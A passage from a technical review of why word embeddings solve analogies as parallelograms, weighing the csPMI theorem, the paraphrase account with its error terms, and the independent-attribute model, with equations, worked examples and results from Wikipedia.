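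The theorem's coplanarity condition supplies 298 of the 300 equations needed for a parallelogram in 300 dimensions. Coplanarity is also a condition on ratios, because the row for king minus the row for queen has the entry log p(w|king) − log p(w|queen) for each word w, which is the logarithm of the ratio in the GloVe conjecture. The csPMI conditions therefore can't replace comparing these ratios across the whole vocabulary.

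### What the revision changed

The paper was revised after it appeared in the 2019 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The revision makes explicit some assumptions that the proofs need, changes the argument that connects word vectors to context vectors, and gives a new derivation of what happens when two word vectors are added, which the published version had treated as an analogy with an imaginary "null word" at the zero vector. The experimental results are the same.

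The published argument was that, because the PMI table is symmetric, word pairs that share an offset r have context vectors that share the offset λr. Symmetry doesn't guarantee this. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 10, all the dot products stay the same, so an exact fit remains exact, and parallelograms remain parallelograms. But the distances between word vectors change, so the table alone can't determine them. The revised argument uses the explicit relation $x_c=\lambda x$, which fixes the distances up to scale.

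A second objection to that relation comes from Allen and Hospedales, who raised it against earlier theories that set each word's two vectors equal. If the vectors are equal, every entry in the PMI table is a dot product between two vectors from a single set. Such a table is always positive semi-definite, which means that if you assign any number to each word, multiply each entry by the numbers for its row and column, and add up the results, the total is never negative. Allen and Hospedales report that PMI tables from typical corpora don't have this property. Multiplying by a positive λ only rescales the table, so the revised theorem still has the problem, though its assumption is now easier to see.

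Under the stated assumptions, λ times the squared length of the vector for "the" equals log ρ − log p(the) − log k. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and k = 5, this is negative unless ρ is at least 0.25. A squared length cannot be negative, so at least a quarter of every word's neighbours would have to be the word itself, which does not happen in ordinary text.

Measurements of trained vectors also suggest that $x_c=\lambda x$ doesn't hold for positive λ. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) cites a 2017 finding by Mimno and Thompson that skip-gram's word vectors point in roughly the same direction as one another, while word vectors and context vectors tend to have negative dot products. If the relation held, the average dot product over all word–context pairs would be λ times the squared length of the mean word vector, which can't be negative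 when λ is positive.

A looser relation, $x_c=\lambda x+t$ with the same vector t for every word, would avoid both difficulties. It lets the two sets of vectors point in different directions while keeping their offsets parallel, and the distance formula needs only the offsets. It would also be compatible with the reported finding that λ is close to 1 in practice. But the formula would still fail for words that nearly always occur together. Suppose that Hong and Kong each make up 20% of the other's neighbours, and that ρ is 1%. Then csPMI is log 0.04 ≈ −3.2 and 2 log ρ is −9.2, which gives a negative squared distance, −6.0/λ. The formula can hold only if no two words have a higher csPMI with each other than a word has with itself.

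The assumption of a common ρ is also approximate. The distance formula requires the ratio of p(w, w) to p(w) to be constant. Ethayarajh et al. support this with a strong correlation of 0.825 between the two, but that leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

One direction of the theorem does without the relation between word vectors and context vectors. If king − queen exactly equals man − woman, then, writing K, Q, M and W for the four words, the symmetry of the table gives

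$$(K-Q)\cdot(K_c-Q_c)=(M-W)\cdot(K_c-Q_c)=(K-Q)\cdot(M_c-W_c)=(M-W)\cdot(M_c-W_c)$$

Together with a common ρ, this makes csPMI(king, queen) equal to csPMI(man, woman). An exact parallelogram therefore implies equal csPMI even if the PMI table is not positive semi-definite. Only the converse, that equal csPMI implies a parallelogram, relies on distances. The ratio result needs neither the relation nor a common ρ, because it does not involve the length of an offset.

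There is also evidence that csPMI is not the cause of the parallelogram. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) reports that the structure supporting analogies remains when the co-occurrences of the analogy's own words, such as king with man and queen with woman, are removed from the data. These are the counts in condition 2, and removing them would change the vectors if the fit were exact. But vectors with a few hundred dimensions depend on thousands of other counts, so a few missing ones make little difference. The ratio account is consistent with this result because king–man and queen–woman are only a few of the many comparisons it uses.

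### Why inexact vectors still solve analogies

The exact conditions never hold for the word vectors people use, which have too few dimensions to reproduce the PMI table. Ethayarajh et al. give three reasons why analogies work anyway.

The first is loose matching, which the half-gap condition of the previous section makes precise.

Their second reason is that few cells of the table have to be right. For a set of n word pairs, the distance conditions involve n² + 2n cells. For king, queen, man and woman, that makes eight of the 36 billion cells in Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia table: four for the sides of the parallelogram and four for each word paired with itself. However, the count leaves out coplanarity, as the authors say, and coplanarity involves the whole rows of the four words, or about 758,000 cells in that table. This reason therefore applies only to the two length equations, not to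 the other 298.

The third reason is that analogies mostly involve frequent pairs, which have smaller reconstruction errors. Ethayarajh et al. sampled word pairs from Wikipedia and compared the dot products of their skip-gram vectors with PMI − log k. The errors were roughly normally distributed around zero, with less spread for frequent pairs. Ethayarajh et al. suggest that errors on rare pairs may be useful, because they would break up accidental parallelograms for which the text provides little evidence. They think this could explain why reducing the number of dimensions improves analogy scores up to a point.

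The formal argument assumes that the variance of the error shrinks to zero as a pair's count grows. This can't be literally true at a fixed d. Duplicating the corpus doubles every count but leaves every PMI unchanged, so the best-fitting vectors have the same errors. What matters is a pair's frequency relative to other pairs, which determines its weight in training. This explains why frequent pairs fit better, but it doesn't imply that their errors become negligible.

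### Fourteen relations in Wikipedia

To test the theorem, Ethayarajh et al. counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia, trained skip-gram vectors on the same text, and ran the standard test on the Google set, with the 100,000 most frequent words as candidates. If the pairs in a relation share one offset, they should all have the same csPMI, so relations with low csPMI variance should be easier to solve.

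| Relation | Median pair frequency | Mean csPMI | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3,436.5 | −9.8 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| Capitals of the world | 980 | −9.3 | 0.496 | 93.2% |
| Nationality adjectives | 3,147 | −10.7 | 1.651 | 91.8% |
| Plurals | 342.5 | −11.8 | 0.590 | 87.7% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | −15.1 | 1.160 | 87.2% |
| Male and female terms | 1,855 | −11.2 | 2.897 | 83.6% |
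| Superlatives | 100.5 | −15.6 | 2.693 | 75.7% |
| Cities and states | 4,483 | −10.1 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Plural verbs | 180 | −14.7 | 2.140 | 74.0% |
| Present participles | 334 | −14.5 | 2.969 | 66.3% |
| Past tense | 444 | −14.8 | 1.022 | 65.1% |
| Opposites | 49 | −15.6 | 3.003 | 55.4% |
| Adjectives to adverbs | 46 | −17.5 | 1.991 | 50.0% |
| Currencies | 19 | −15.9 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

Across fourteen relations, the correlation between accuracy and the variance of csPMI is −0.70, which is significant at the 1% level. With so few relations, a single one can have a large effect, and currencies are extreme on both measures. Without currencies, the correlation weakens to −0.57 and is no longer significant at that level. Two of the remaining thirteen relations are about capitals, so those two aren't really independent.

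Frequency is an obvious confound, because almost any theory would predict better vectors for words that appear together more often in the training data. Across the fourteen rows, accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of median pair frequency, slightly stronger than its correlation with csPMI variance. But frequency doesn't account for the whole effect. If we hold log frequency constant, the correlation between accuracy and csPMI variance is still −0.65, or −0.59 without currencies. For example, cities and states have the most frequent pairs in the table, but their variance is high and their accuracy is only middling. Past tense has low variance and more frequent pairs than plurals, yet its accuracy is only 65.1%.

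Rare pairs could also inflate the variance directly, because csPMI is harder to estimate from small counts. For a pair seen 19 times, random variation in the count is about 23%, which changes csPMI by roughly 0.46 and adds about 0.2 to the variance, or 5% of the variance for currencies. Pairs seen two or three times would add more, but estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason for the spread.

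The currency and city relations have another problem, because several first words share the same second word. If one offset led exactly from Argentina to peso and from Mexico to peso, the vectors for Argentina and Mexico would have to be identical. The same is true of two cities in one state. No exact offset is therefore possible for these relations, however much text the model is trained on, and the best approximate offset has a residual that depends on how far apart the country or city vectors are. This could lower accuracy on both relations independently of frequency.

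Ethayarajh and colleagues give two further reasons why an analogy can fail. First, words can have several senses, and csPMI mixes the counts for all of them. For this reason, they expect open : closed and high : low to fail, although the analogy makes sense to a reader. Second, two pairs may not have the same csPMI in a particular corpus, especially if the pairs are rare.

They also point out that mean csPMI follows the type of relation, from geography at the top through verb forms to adjectives, while mean PMI shows no such order. Similar relations should have similar offsets, and the two capital relations do have similar means. But csPMI reflects only the length of an offset, not its direction. Opposites and superlatives are different relations, yet their means are almost the same, at −15.630 and −15.632.

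The most direct test of the distance formula used random word pairs from Wikipedia instead of analogies. The correlation between −csPMI and the squared distance between word vectors was 0.502, or 0.514 after scaling the vectors to equal length. With an exact fit and the assumptions above, the correlation would be 1. Random pairs are a hard test, since most of them are rare and have large reconstruction errors. Still, csPMI accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in squared distance, so it predicts the distance between an arbitrary pair of word vectors poorly.

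## The paraphrase explanation and its error terms

Matching frequency ratios would explain the parallelogram, but not why words with related meanings should have matching ratios. One proposal is that one pair of words in an analogy can paraphrase the other. A passage that mentions both a king and a woman may be about much the same things as one that mentions both a queen and a man, so the two pairs of words should have similar neighbours.

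### Adding word vectors

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, started with simpler sums, such as man + royal = king. Ideally, king would paraphrase the set {man, royal} if every word w were as likely to appear near king as near man and royal together. No real word meets this condition exactly, so they take the word c that comes closest to the set C, in the sense of minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

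$$\sum_w p(w\mid C)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid C)}{p(w\mid c)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

They worked with skip-gram in its original form, without negative sampling, where p(w|x) is proportional to $\exp(x\cdot w_c)$. They also assumed that the words in the set occur independently of one another once we know the neighbour w. For a set of two words, x and y, Bayes' rule then gives

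$$p(w\mid x,y)\ \propto\ \frac{p(w\mid x)\,p(w\mid y)}{p(w)}\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\big((x+y)\cdot w_c\big)}{p(w)}$$

If all words are equally frequent, p(w) is constant, and the right-hand side is the distribution for a single word whose vector is x + y. The sum is therefore exactly the vector of the ideal paraphrase. If frequencies are unequal, dividing by p(w) gives rare neighbours extra weight, and the best vector is generally not the sum. Finding it requires solving a system of nonlinear equations.

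Gittens and colleagues say that their assumption of equal word frequencies is unrealistic, since frequencies in real text are extremely unequal. But they point out that Mikolov's group got more accurate sums after making word frequencies in the training data more even.

The assumption of equal word frequencies matters less for analogies. Suppose that man paraphrases {woman, R} and king paraphrases {queen, R}, where R is whatever distinguishes the words in each pair and needn't be an actual word. With equal frequencies, man = woman + R and king = queen + R. Subtracting one equation from the other removes R and leaves the parallelogram, man − king = woman − queen. If both paraphrases are exact, the division by p(w) appears on both sides and cancels. The parallelogram then holds even with unequal frequencies, unless the context vectors all lie in a flat region with fewer than d dimensions.

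But the paraphrases are not exact. Allen notes that some word always has the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large and the word is a poor substitute. He also considers the independence assumption too strong, and observes that Seonwoo and colleagues kept it when they extended the argument to negative sampling in 2019.

### An exact identity with error terms

Allen and Hospedales assume neither independence nor a perfect paraphrase. Instead, they add a term to the equation for each way in which the ideal can fail. For the pairs {king, woman} and {queen, man} and a neighbour c, the terms are:

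- The paraphrase error, $\pi(c)=\log\dfrac{p(c\mid \text{queen, man})}{p(c\mid \text{king, woman})}$, which compares how often c appears near each pair. The second pair paraphrases the first if this is close to zero for every c.
- The conditional dependence, $s_{kw}(c)=\log\dfrac{p(\text{king, woman}\mid c)}{p(\text{king}\mid c)\,p(\text{woman}\mid c)}$, which is zero if king and woman occur independently near c. There is a matching term $s_{qm}(c)$ for queen and man.
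- The mutual dependence, $t_{kw}=\log\dfrac{p(\text{king, woman})}{p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman})}$, which is the PMI of king and woman and does not vary with c. Again, queen and man have their own term, $t_{qm}$.

By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid\text{king, woman})}{p(c)}=\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{king})+\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{woman})+s_{kw}(c)-t_{kw}$$

Subtracting this from the same equation for queen and man, and rearranging, gives

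$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{queen})={}&\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{king})-\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{man})+\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{woman})\\&+\pi(c)+\big(s_{kw}(c)-s_{qm}(c)\big)-\big(t_{kw}-t_{qm}\big)\end{aligned}$$

This identity holds exactly for any four words, related or not, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. The first line is the parallelogram relation, and the second is its error.

Here is how it works for the neighbour "throne", with invented figures.

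| Words present | How often throne appears nearby, relative to chance |
|---|---|
| king | 30 |
| woman | 0.9 |
| queen | 25 |
| man | 1 |
| king and woman together | 18 |
| queen and man together | 20 |

The paraphrase error is log(20/18) ≈ 0.105. The product of the separate figures for king and woman is 27, but the actual figure for the two together is 18, so their dependence terms come to log(18/27) ≈ −0.405. For queen and man, they come to log(20/25) ≈ −0.223. These are subtracted, so the total error is 0.105 − 0.405 + 0.223 ≈ −0.077.

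We get the same number without the last two rows of the table, because log(25 × 1) − log(30 × 0.9) ≈ −0.077. Apart from its sign, this is the mismatch between frequency ratios that must be near zero under the GloVe conjecture. The paraphrase account therefore predicts the same parallelograms as the ratio account, but it tries to explain the mismatch through the meanings of the words.

Replacing 18 and 20 with other positive numbers would change the individual error terms but not their total, because each number is added once and subtracted once in the identity. This limits what the paraphrase error can explain. Skip-gram trains on word pairs, and the parallelogram's error in the PMI table depends only on pairs. A good paraphrase leads to a small error only if the dependence terms are also small or nearly cancel.

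Allen and Hospedales expect dependence errors to cancel more easily in analogies than in sums, because each dependence term for king and woman has a counterpart for queen and man. In the sum man + royal = king, the terms for man and royal have no counterpart. Negative sampling also adds a log k error to sums of two word vectors, but not to analogies. The dependence errors in sums can be systematic. Allen cites a 2016 study of adjective-noun phrases by Paperno and Baroni, in which adding the PMI values of the two words overestimated the PMI of the phrase in 92% of examples.

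### From an analogy to a paraphrase

The identity doesn't explain why {queen, man} should paraphrase {king, woman}. Allen and Hospedales answer this with a definition of analogy. They treat "man is to woman" as a transformation, in which we add some words to man and others to woman until the two sets have similar neighbours. Two pairs form an analogy if the same additions work for both.

For man and woman, adding woman to the first set and man to the second always works, because both sets become {man, woman}. The same additions turn king into {king, woman} and queen into {queen, man}. If the dependence errors are small, these two sets must also have similar neighbours for the analogy to hold.

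The paraphrase therefore follows from the definition. Whether the analogies people recognise satisfy the definition is an empirical question, and Allen accepts that some may not.

### What the projection can hide

So far the parallelogram is between rows of the PMI table, not between word vectors. If training minimised the squared difference between dot products and PMI, each word vector would be a fixed linear function of its row. Multiplying the row by a matrix $C^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of the matrix of context vectors, would give the word vector. Linear functions preserve sums and differences, so the identity would carry over:

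$$\text{queen}=\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}+C^{\dagger}(\text{error terms})$$

If the function from skip-gram's PMI rows to its word vectors were a linear projection, the residual of the word vectors would be the projected error with its sign reversed. But the function is not linear, and skip-gram doesn't minimise squared error. Allen and Hospedales assume without proof that the function preserves sums well enough.

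A parallelogram does not prove that there is a paraphrase. A linear map from 100,000 dimensions to 300 sends at least 99,700 independent directions to zero, and any part of the error in those directions disappears. If the map kept 300 directions and dropped the rest, an error pointing in a random direction would keep about √(300/100,000), or 5.5%, of its length. Four word vectors could therefore nearly form a parallelogram even if the two pairs of words had very different neighbours.

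Large dependence errors in the full table could also cancel a large paraphrase error. Allen and Hospedales consider this highly unlikely, because it would have to happen for almost every neighbour at once. Their argument is persuasive if the error terms vary independently. But if the frequency ratios match for some other reason, the errors necessarily cancel for every neighbour. In the throne example, lowering woman's figure from 0.9 to 25/30 makes the total error zero, while the paraphrase error remains 0.105.

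They computed the error terms for king and queen from text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, and found that the total was smallest for queen. By the identity, however, the total is the difference between the target vector and the candidate's vector, so the result confirms that queen is the nearest word but doesn't show that a good paraphrase is the reason.

### Fournier and Dunbar's test

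In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested the account on the same corpus. They trained 500-dimensional skip-gram vectors with one negative sample per real pair, using settings meant to bring training as close as possible to factorising the PMI table.

Fournier and Dunbar first checked the linear map. For each of the 10,000 most frequent words, they compared the trained vector with the one the map gives, after replacing infinite PMI values with zero. The mean correlation was 0.643. King was one of the best at 0.825, while many words were around 0.55. Fournier and Dunbar thought this might be linear enough for the argument. That is generous, since a correlation of 0.643 accounts for only about 41% of the variance in a vector's coordinates. The remaining 59% could easily be larger than an analogy's residual, unless it is similar for all four words and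 cancels.

The paraphrases were much harder to measure. Only 16% of the word pairs needed for the BATS analogies, such as king and woman, ever appeared together in a five-word window, so the error terms are undefined for the other 84%.

For the pairs that did appear together, Fournier and Dunbar measured the length of each error vector. Average paraphrase errors ranged from 97 to 432 across 30 relations. The combined dependence errors ranged from 514 to 1,302 and were at least three times as large as the paraphrase error in every relation, so the dependence errors did not cancel on these counts. But zero counts heavily affect these lengths. Where a zero made a logarithm infinite, Fournier and Dunbar substituted the logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵ or its negative, which is about 34.5 in size. At that size, 26 neighbours seen with one pair but not the other would be enough to give a paraphrase error of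 176.

Their main test was whether the paraphrase error could identify the right answer. For each analogy, they ranked all 10⁸ possible pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how closely each pair's neighbours matched those of one side of the analogy. If good paraphrases explained the success of analogies, the other side should have ranked near the top. Its average rank was between 1 million and 10 million in 22 of the 30 relations, and ranged from 727,000 to 52 million across all 30.

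A random pair would have an average rank of about 50 million, so a rank of five million is much better than chance. Some of this advantage probably comes from topic, since a pair of words about royalty should share more neighbours with {king, woman} than a random pair. Even so, millions of wrong pairs have a smaller paraphrase error than the right one. The analogy test is easier in one respect, because it fixes three words and searches only for the fourth. Fournier and Dunbar therefore also limited the search to pairs containing at least one of the correct words, but the right pair still ranked very low.

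Sparse counts may explain part of this failure. Suppose two pairs have 100 recorded neighbours each, share 40 of them, and have the same value for every recorded neighbour. The distance between their lists is √120 times that value, but the distance from either list to an empty one is √100 times it. Pairs with hardly any recorded neighbours can therefore rank as closer than a genuine paraphrase.

Allen and Hospedales assumed a corpus and window large enough for every relevant probability to be above zero, and text8 with a five-word window doesn't meet that condition. Fournier and Dunbar reply that they trained their vectors with the same window and still reached the usual accuracy on BATS. This is a strong argument against the idea that skip-gram learns analogies by observing king and woman together, but a weaker one against the identity, because the vectors depend on counts of word pairs,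 which are far more plentiful than counts of a neighbour with two other words. The true paraphrase errors might still be small, but text8 has too little data to estimate them.

In his 2022 thesis, Allen acknowledges that these three-word counts are sparse and subject to sampling error, which makes the error terms hard to compute. He also notes that the theory doesn't analyse the projection that skip-gram actually performs, or explain why the analogy test has to exclude the three input words or why some types of relation work much better than others. Fournier and Dunbar found that the error terms did little to explain these differences between relations, since their sizes were fairly similar across relations even though analogy accuracy varied greatly.

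## The explanation from shared word attributes

The ratio and paraphrase accounts do not explain why the ratios for king and queen should match those for man and woman across thousands of neighbours. A third explanation treats each word as a set of attributes, such as royal or non-royal, female or male, and singular or plural. It assumes that each attribute has its own effect on a word's neighbours, regardless of the word's other attributes. Under this assumption, being female has the same effect on the neighbours of a royal word as on those of a non-royal one, and the strongest directions in the co-occurrence table correspond to the attributes.

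### Random walks and semantic distance

Two papers from 2016 had already derived word vectors from a hidden space of meanings. In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, Sanjeev Arora and his co-authors modelled a text as a slow random walk. A point that represents the current topic drifts through the space, and words whose vectors point in a similar direction are the most likely to appear next. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, a thesis that Arora supervised, summarises what follows. Up to a small error,

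$$\log p(w,w')\approx c\,\lVert w+w'\rVert^2-2\log Z,\qquad \log p(w)\approx c\,\lVert w\rVert^2-\log Z$$

where c and Z are constants. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the first expression leaves 2c w·w′, so the PMI of two words is proportional to the dot product of their vectors.

The derivation requires the word vectors to be spread evenly, with about the same average squared component in every direction. Arora's group also used this even spread to argue that low dimension reduces noise. Fitting a word vector to its row of the PMI table means estimating perhaps 300 numbers from 100,000 noisy entries, so most of the noise averages out. The even spread keeps any direction from magnifying the noise, which is why $\sigma_{\min}(C)$ appears in the residual bound in the section on frequency ratios.

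But Mimno and Thompson found in 2017 that skip-gram's word vectors point in roughly the same direction, which contradicts even spread. If word vectors of equal length had an average cosine of only 0.1, a single direction would account for at least a tenth of their total squared length. With even spread in 300 dimensions, each direction would account for 1/300.

*Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces* (Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2016) also starts from a random walk, in which words close in meaning appear together more often. Distances in the semantic space can then be recovered from co-occurrence counts. This could explain how training reproduces parallelograms already in the semantic space, but not why the space has them.

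### Attributes that act independently

Daniel Korchinski, Yasaman Bahri, Dhruva Karkada and Matthieu Wyart built the parallelograms into the space itself in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They represent a word as a list of m attributes, each +1 or −1, and start with a vocabulary that contains all $2^m$ combinations. Let M(i, j) be how many times more often words i and j occur together than by chance, so that PMI is log M. The main assumption is that M is a product with one factor for each attribute:

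$$M(i,j)=\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{m} f_k(\alpha_i^k,\alpha_j^k)$$

Here $\alpha_i^k$ is word i's value for attribute k. If half of all word occurrences have the attribute, the factor is $1+s_k$ when the two words agree and $1-s_k$ when they differ, where the strength $s_k$ is between 0 and 1. Each agreement at most doubles the rate, so two words that occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance must agree on at least five attributes.

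For a rarer attribute, let p be the share of word occurrences that have it and let q = p/(1 − p). The factor is 1 + s if both words have the attribute, 1 − qs if only one does, and 1 + q²s if neither does. With p = 0.2 and s = 0.5, these are 1.5, 0.875 and about 1.03. Sharing a rare attribute therefore increases how often two words occur together much more than both lacking it does.

The parallelogram follows almost immediately. The logarithm turns the product into a sum,

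$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log f_k(\alpha_i^k,\alpha_j^k)$$

and changing one attribute of word i changes only one term. The change depends on the neighbour j but not on the rest of word i. Going from man to woman therefore changes the PMI row by exactly as much as going from king to queen, and the GloVe ratio condition holds exactly.

The conclusion of this derivation is very close to its assumption. If changing an attribute always multiplies the frequencies of neighbours by the same ratios, then M already has the product form. The model therefore doesn't explain why attributes in real language should act independently. Its main contribution is to show what else follows if they do, including how many dimensions the vectors need and how much disturbance the parallelograms can withstand.

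### A vocabulary of four words

If the two attributes are royal and female, each with s = 0.5, then two words that match on both have a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, two that match on only one have 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and two that match on neither have 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Word | Ratio M with queen | PMI with queen |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.75 | −0.288 |
| man | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| woman | 0.75 | −0.288 |
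| queen | 2.25 | 0.811 |

For the logarithms, king − man + woman − queen is zero, apart from rounding, because 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.25 × 2.25. For the raw ratios, the same expression is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.75 − 2.25 = −1. The same attributes therefore give an exact parallelogram with logarithms but a large residual with raw ratios.

The difference also appears in the eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table is a vector that the table only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. To get the best d-dimensional word vectors in the least-squares sense, we keep the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every word then has one coordinate for each of these eigenvectors.

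With the words in the order man, woman, king, queen, the table of raw ratios is a Kronecker product, which means that each entry of one small table is multiplied by the whole of another:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=P\otimes P=\begin{pmatrix}1.5P&0.5P\\0.5P&1.5P\end{pmatrix}$$

The first P represents royalty and the second represents sex. P has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. In a Kronecker product, eigenvectors combine in the same way as the tables, and their eigenvalues multiply. M therefore has eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 1, which give these word vectors:

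| Word | Constant | Royal | Female | Royal × female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| king | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.5 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

With d = 2, man and woman have the same vector, and so do king and queen. With d = 3, the four words form an exact parallelogram. With d = 4, they no longer do, and the cosine between the two offsets falls from 1 to 0.33. The residual has length 2 and the offset woman − man has length 1.73, so king is closer to the target than queen.

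For the PMI table, the eigenvalue of the fourth direction is zero, so that coordinate disappears and there is nothing to break the parallelogram.

### Why the logarithm needs so few dimensions

The same pattern holds for any number of attributes. In the symmetric case, the raw table has one eigenvector for every subset of the attributes, with an eigenvalue of $2^m$ times the product of their strengths, so a single attribute has eigenvalue $2^m s_k$ and a pair has $2^m s_k s_l$. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the first two is 0.72, so the eigenvector for that pair ranks above the one for the third attribute. Vectors built from raw ratios can't represent the weak attribute without also including the pair's eigenvector, which spoils analogies that involve both strong attributes. Korchinski and colleagues find nearly perfect parallelograms in raw ratios only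 when the strengths are small and similar and $d$ is at most $m + 1$.

The PMI table needs no such restriction. Any symmetric function of two values that are each +1 or −1 can be written as $\delta+\eta(a+b)+\gamma ab$, and adding these up over the attributes gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\delta+\sum_k\eta_k(\alpha_i^k+\alpha_j^k)+\sum_k\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k$$

For a fixed neighbour j, this is a constant plus a weighted sum of word i's attributes. The table therefore has rank at most m + 1, however the strengths are distributed. For example, with 16 attributes there are 65,536 words, but the rank is at most 17.

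Exact factorisation of the PMI table, which seemed impossible for a practical d, would then need only 17 dimensions. Subtracting log k changes only the constant. This low rank also fits the assumption by Arora's group that the rank of the PMI table is closer to log n than to n for n words. But evenly spread vectors would make the table's d main eigenvalues nearly equal, whereas those of the Wikipedia table vary widely. The attribute model allows this variation because attributes can have different strengths.

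The constant direction may also explain part of Mimno and Thompson's finding. This direction has an eigenvalue of −1.15 in the four-word PMI table, and subtracting log 5 from every cell lowers it to −7.6. Training can fit a negative eigenvalue by giving all word vectors a shared component and all context vectors the opposite one. The word vectors then point in a common direction, and their dot products with context vectors tend to be negative. The shared component doesn't affect analogies because it cancels in every offset.

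### Noise and extra dimensions

Real co-occurrence counts contain errors, so Korchinski and colleagues add an independent random error with standard deviation σ to each cell of the PMI table. The largest eigenvalue of the error matrix is about $2\sigma\sqrt{2^m}$, while the eigenvalues from the attributes grow in proportion to $2^m$. In a large vocabulary, the strongest directions therefore come mainly from the attributes.

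For example, with 16 attributes, all with s = 0.5, and errors with σ = 1, the eigenvalues of the attributes are about 36,000, while the largest eigenvalue from the errors is about 512. Setting d = 17 gives one dimension for the constant and one for each attribute. The errors average out over 65,536 neighbours, so the parallelogram holds closely but not exactly, with a typical residual of about 3% of the offset for a single attribute.

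With d = 300, the other 283 dimensions contain only noise. Each adds 0.008 to a word vector's squared length, but together they add about 2.2, as much as the squared length of a one-attribute offset. The typical cosine between woman − man and queen − king drops to about 0.34, and the residual grows to 1.15 times the length of either offset. This cosine is similar to the average of 0.295 that Fournier and colleagues measured for inflections, though σ = 1 is only an illustrative choice.

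The analogy test still works on these loose parallelograms. Queen is about 2.9 from the target, and a typical word that differs from queen in one attribute is about 3.3 away. King is only 2.6 away, so a distance-based test would return king if input words were allowed, but it would nearly always return queen if they were excluded. The relation can therefore be exact in the underlying statistics while the cosines are low and the test scores are high.

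Korchinski and colleagues estimate that noise makes the analogies fail when d is around $2^{m/2}/\sigma$, which is 256 in this example. Their simulations match this scaling. Their scoring formula keeps the input words among the candidates, which makes their test harder than the standard one.

They also tested the model's predictions on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google set. Accuracy rose within the first few dimensions, at different rates for different relations. Vectors from the logarithm of the ratios were more accurate than vectors from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as d increased. The researchers added 0.01 to every ratio to keep the logarithms finite.

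### Missing words

No language has a word for every combination of attributes. Deleting a word removes a row and a column from the PMI table but leaves the other entries unchanged. Any four remaining words that formed an exact parallelogram therefore still form one.

Deleting words can change how well the strongest directions match individual attributes. If the surviving words were mostly royal women and common men, royal and female would nearly always go together, and one eigenvector would blend the two. Korchinski and colleagues show that when words are deleted at random, the eigenvectors still match the attributes as long as far more words than attributes remain. In one simulation, they kept 15% of the 4,096 words that 12 attributes allow, which removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and also added noise. Analogy accuracy was still excellent once d reached 12.

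Real vocabularies lack some combinations of attributes, and these gaps are far from random. For instance, most words for objects have no female counterpart. Such gaps could blend attributes together, but they wouldn't by themselves break the parallelograms that remain.

### Removing the related pairs

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (2020), Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed sentences in which related words such as king and queen appeared together, and analogies remained accurate. If skip-gram learned the relation between king and queen from those sentences, removing them should have damaged the analogy.

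When the attribute model has many attributes, a related pair provides only a tiny part of the evidence for any one of them. If we set the PMI to zero for every pair of words that differ only in sex, the change matters in a four-word vocabulary, where it leaves a residual of 0.288 in queen's column. With 16 attributes, each word loses only one of its 65,536 entries. Each lost entry is about 5.4, so the matrix of changes can multiply a vector's length by at most about 5.4, which is tiny compared with the attributes' eigenvalues of around 36,000.

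Korchinski and colleagues found similar results on Wikipedia's co-occurrence table, though the removal added noisy directions that eventually harmed analogies when d was large, as in their simulations. The results are good evidence that the parallelograms come from the vocabulary as a whole. They don't show that attributes act independently, since any explanation based on a word's entire row would predict similar results.

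### The order in which training finds the directions

The eigenvectors describe the best possible fit, but skip-gram reaches its vectors by many small steps and may stop before it gets there. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out the path for a simplified version of skip-gram. They approximated the objective by a polynomial, used the same vector for a word and for its role as context, and weighted word pairs so that very frequent ones did not dominate. Training then amounts to matching the dot products, by ordinary least squares, to

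$$M^\star=\frac{2(M-1)}{M+1}$$

This is close to log M when M is near 1, but it always lies between −2 and 2, so it stays finite even for pairs that never occur together.

If the initial vectors are very small, the model learns the eigenvectors of this table one at a time, strongest first. A direction with eigenvalue λ that starts with squared size ε takes a time of about

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

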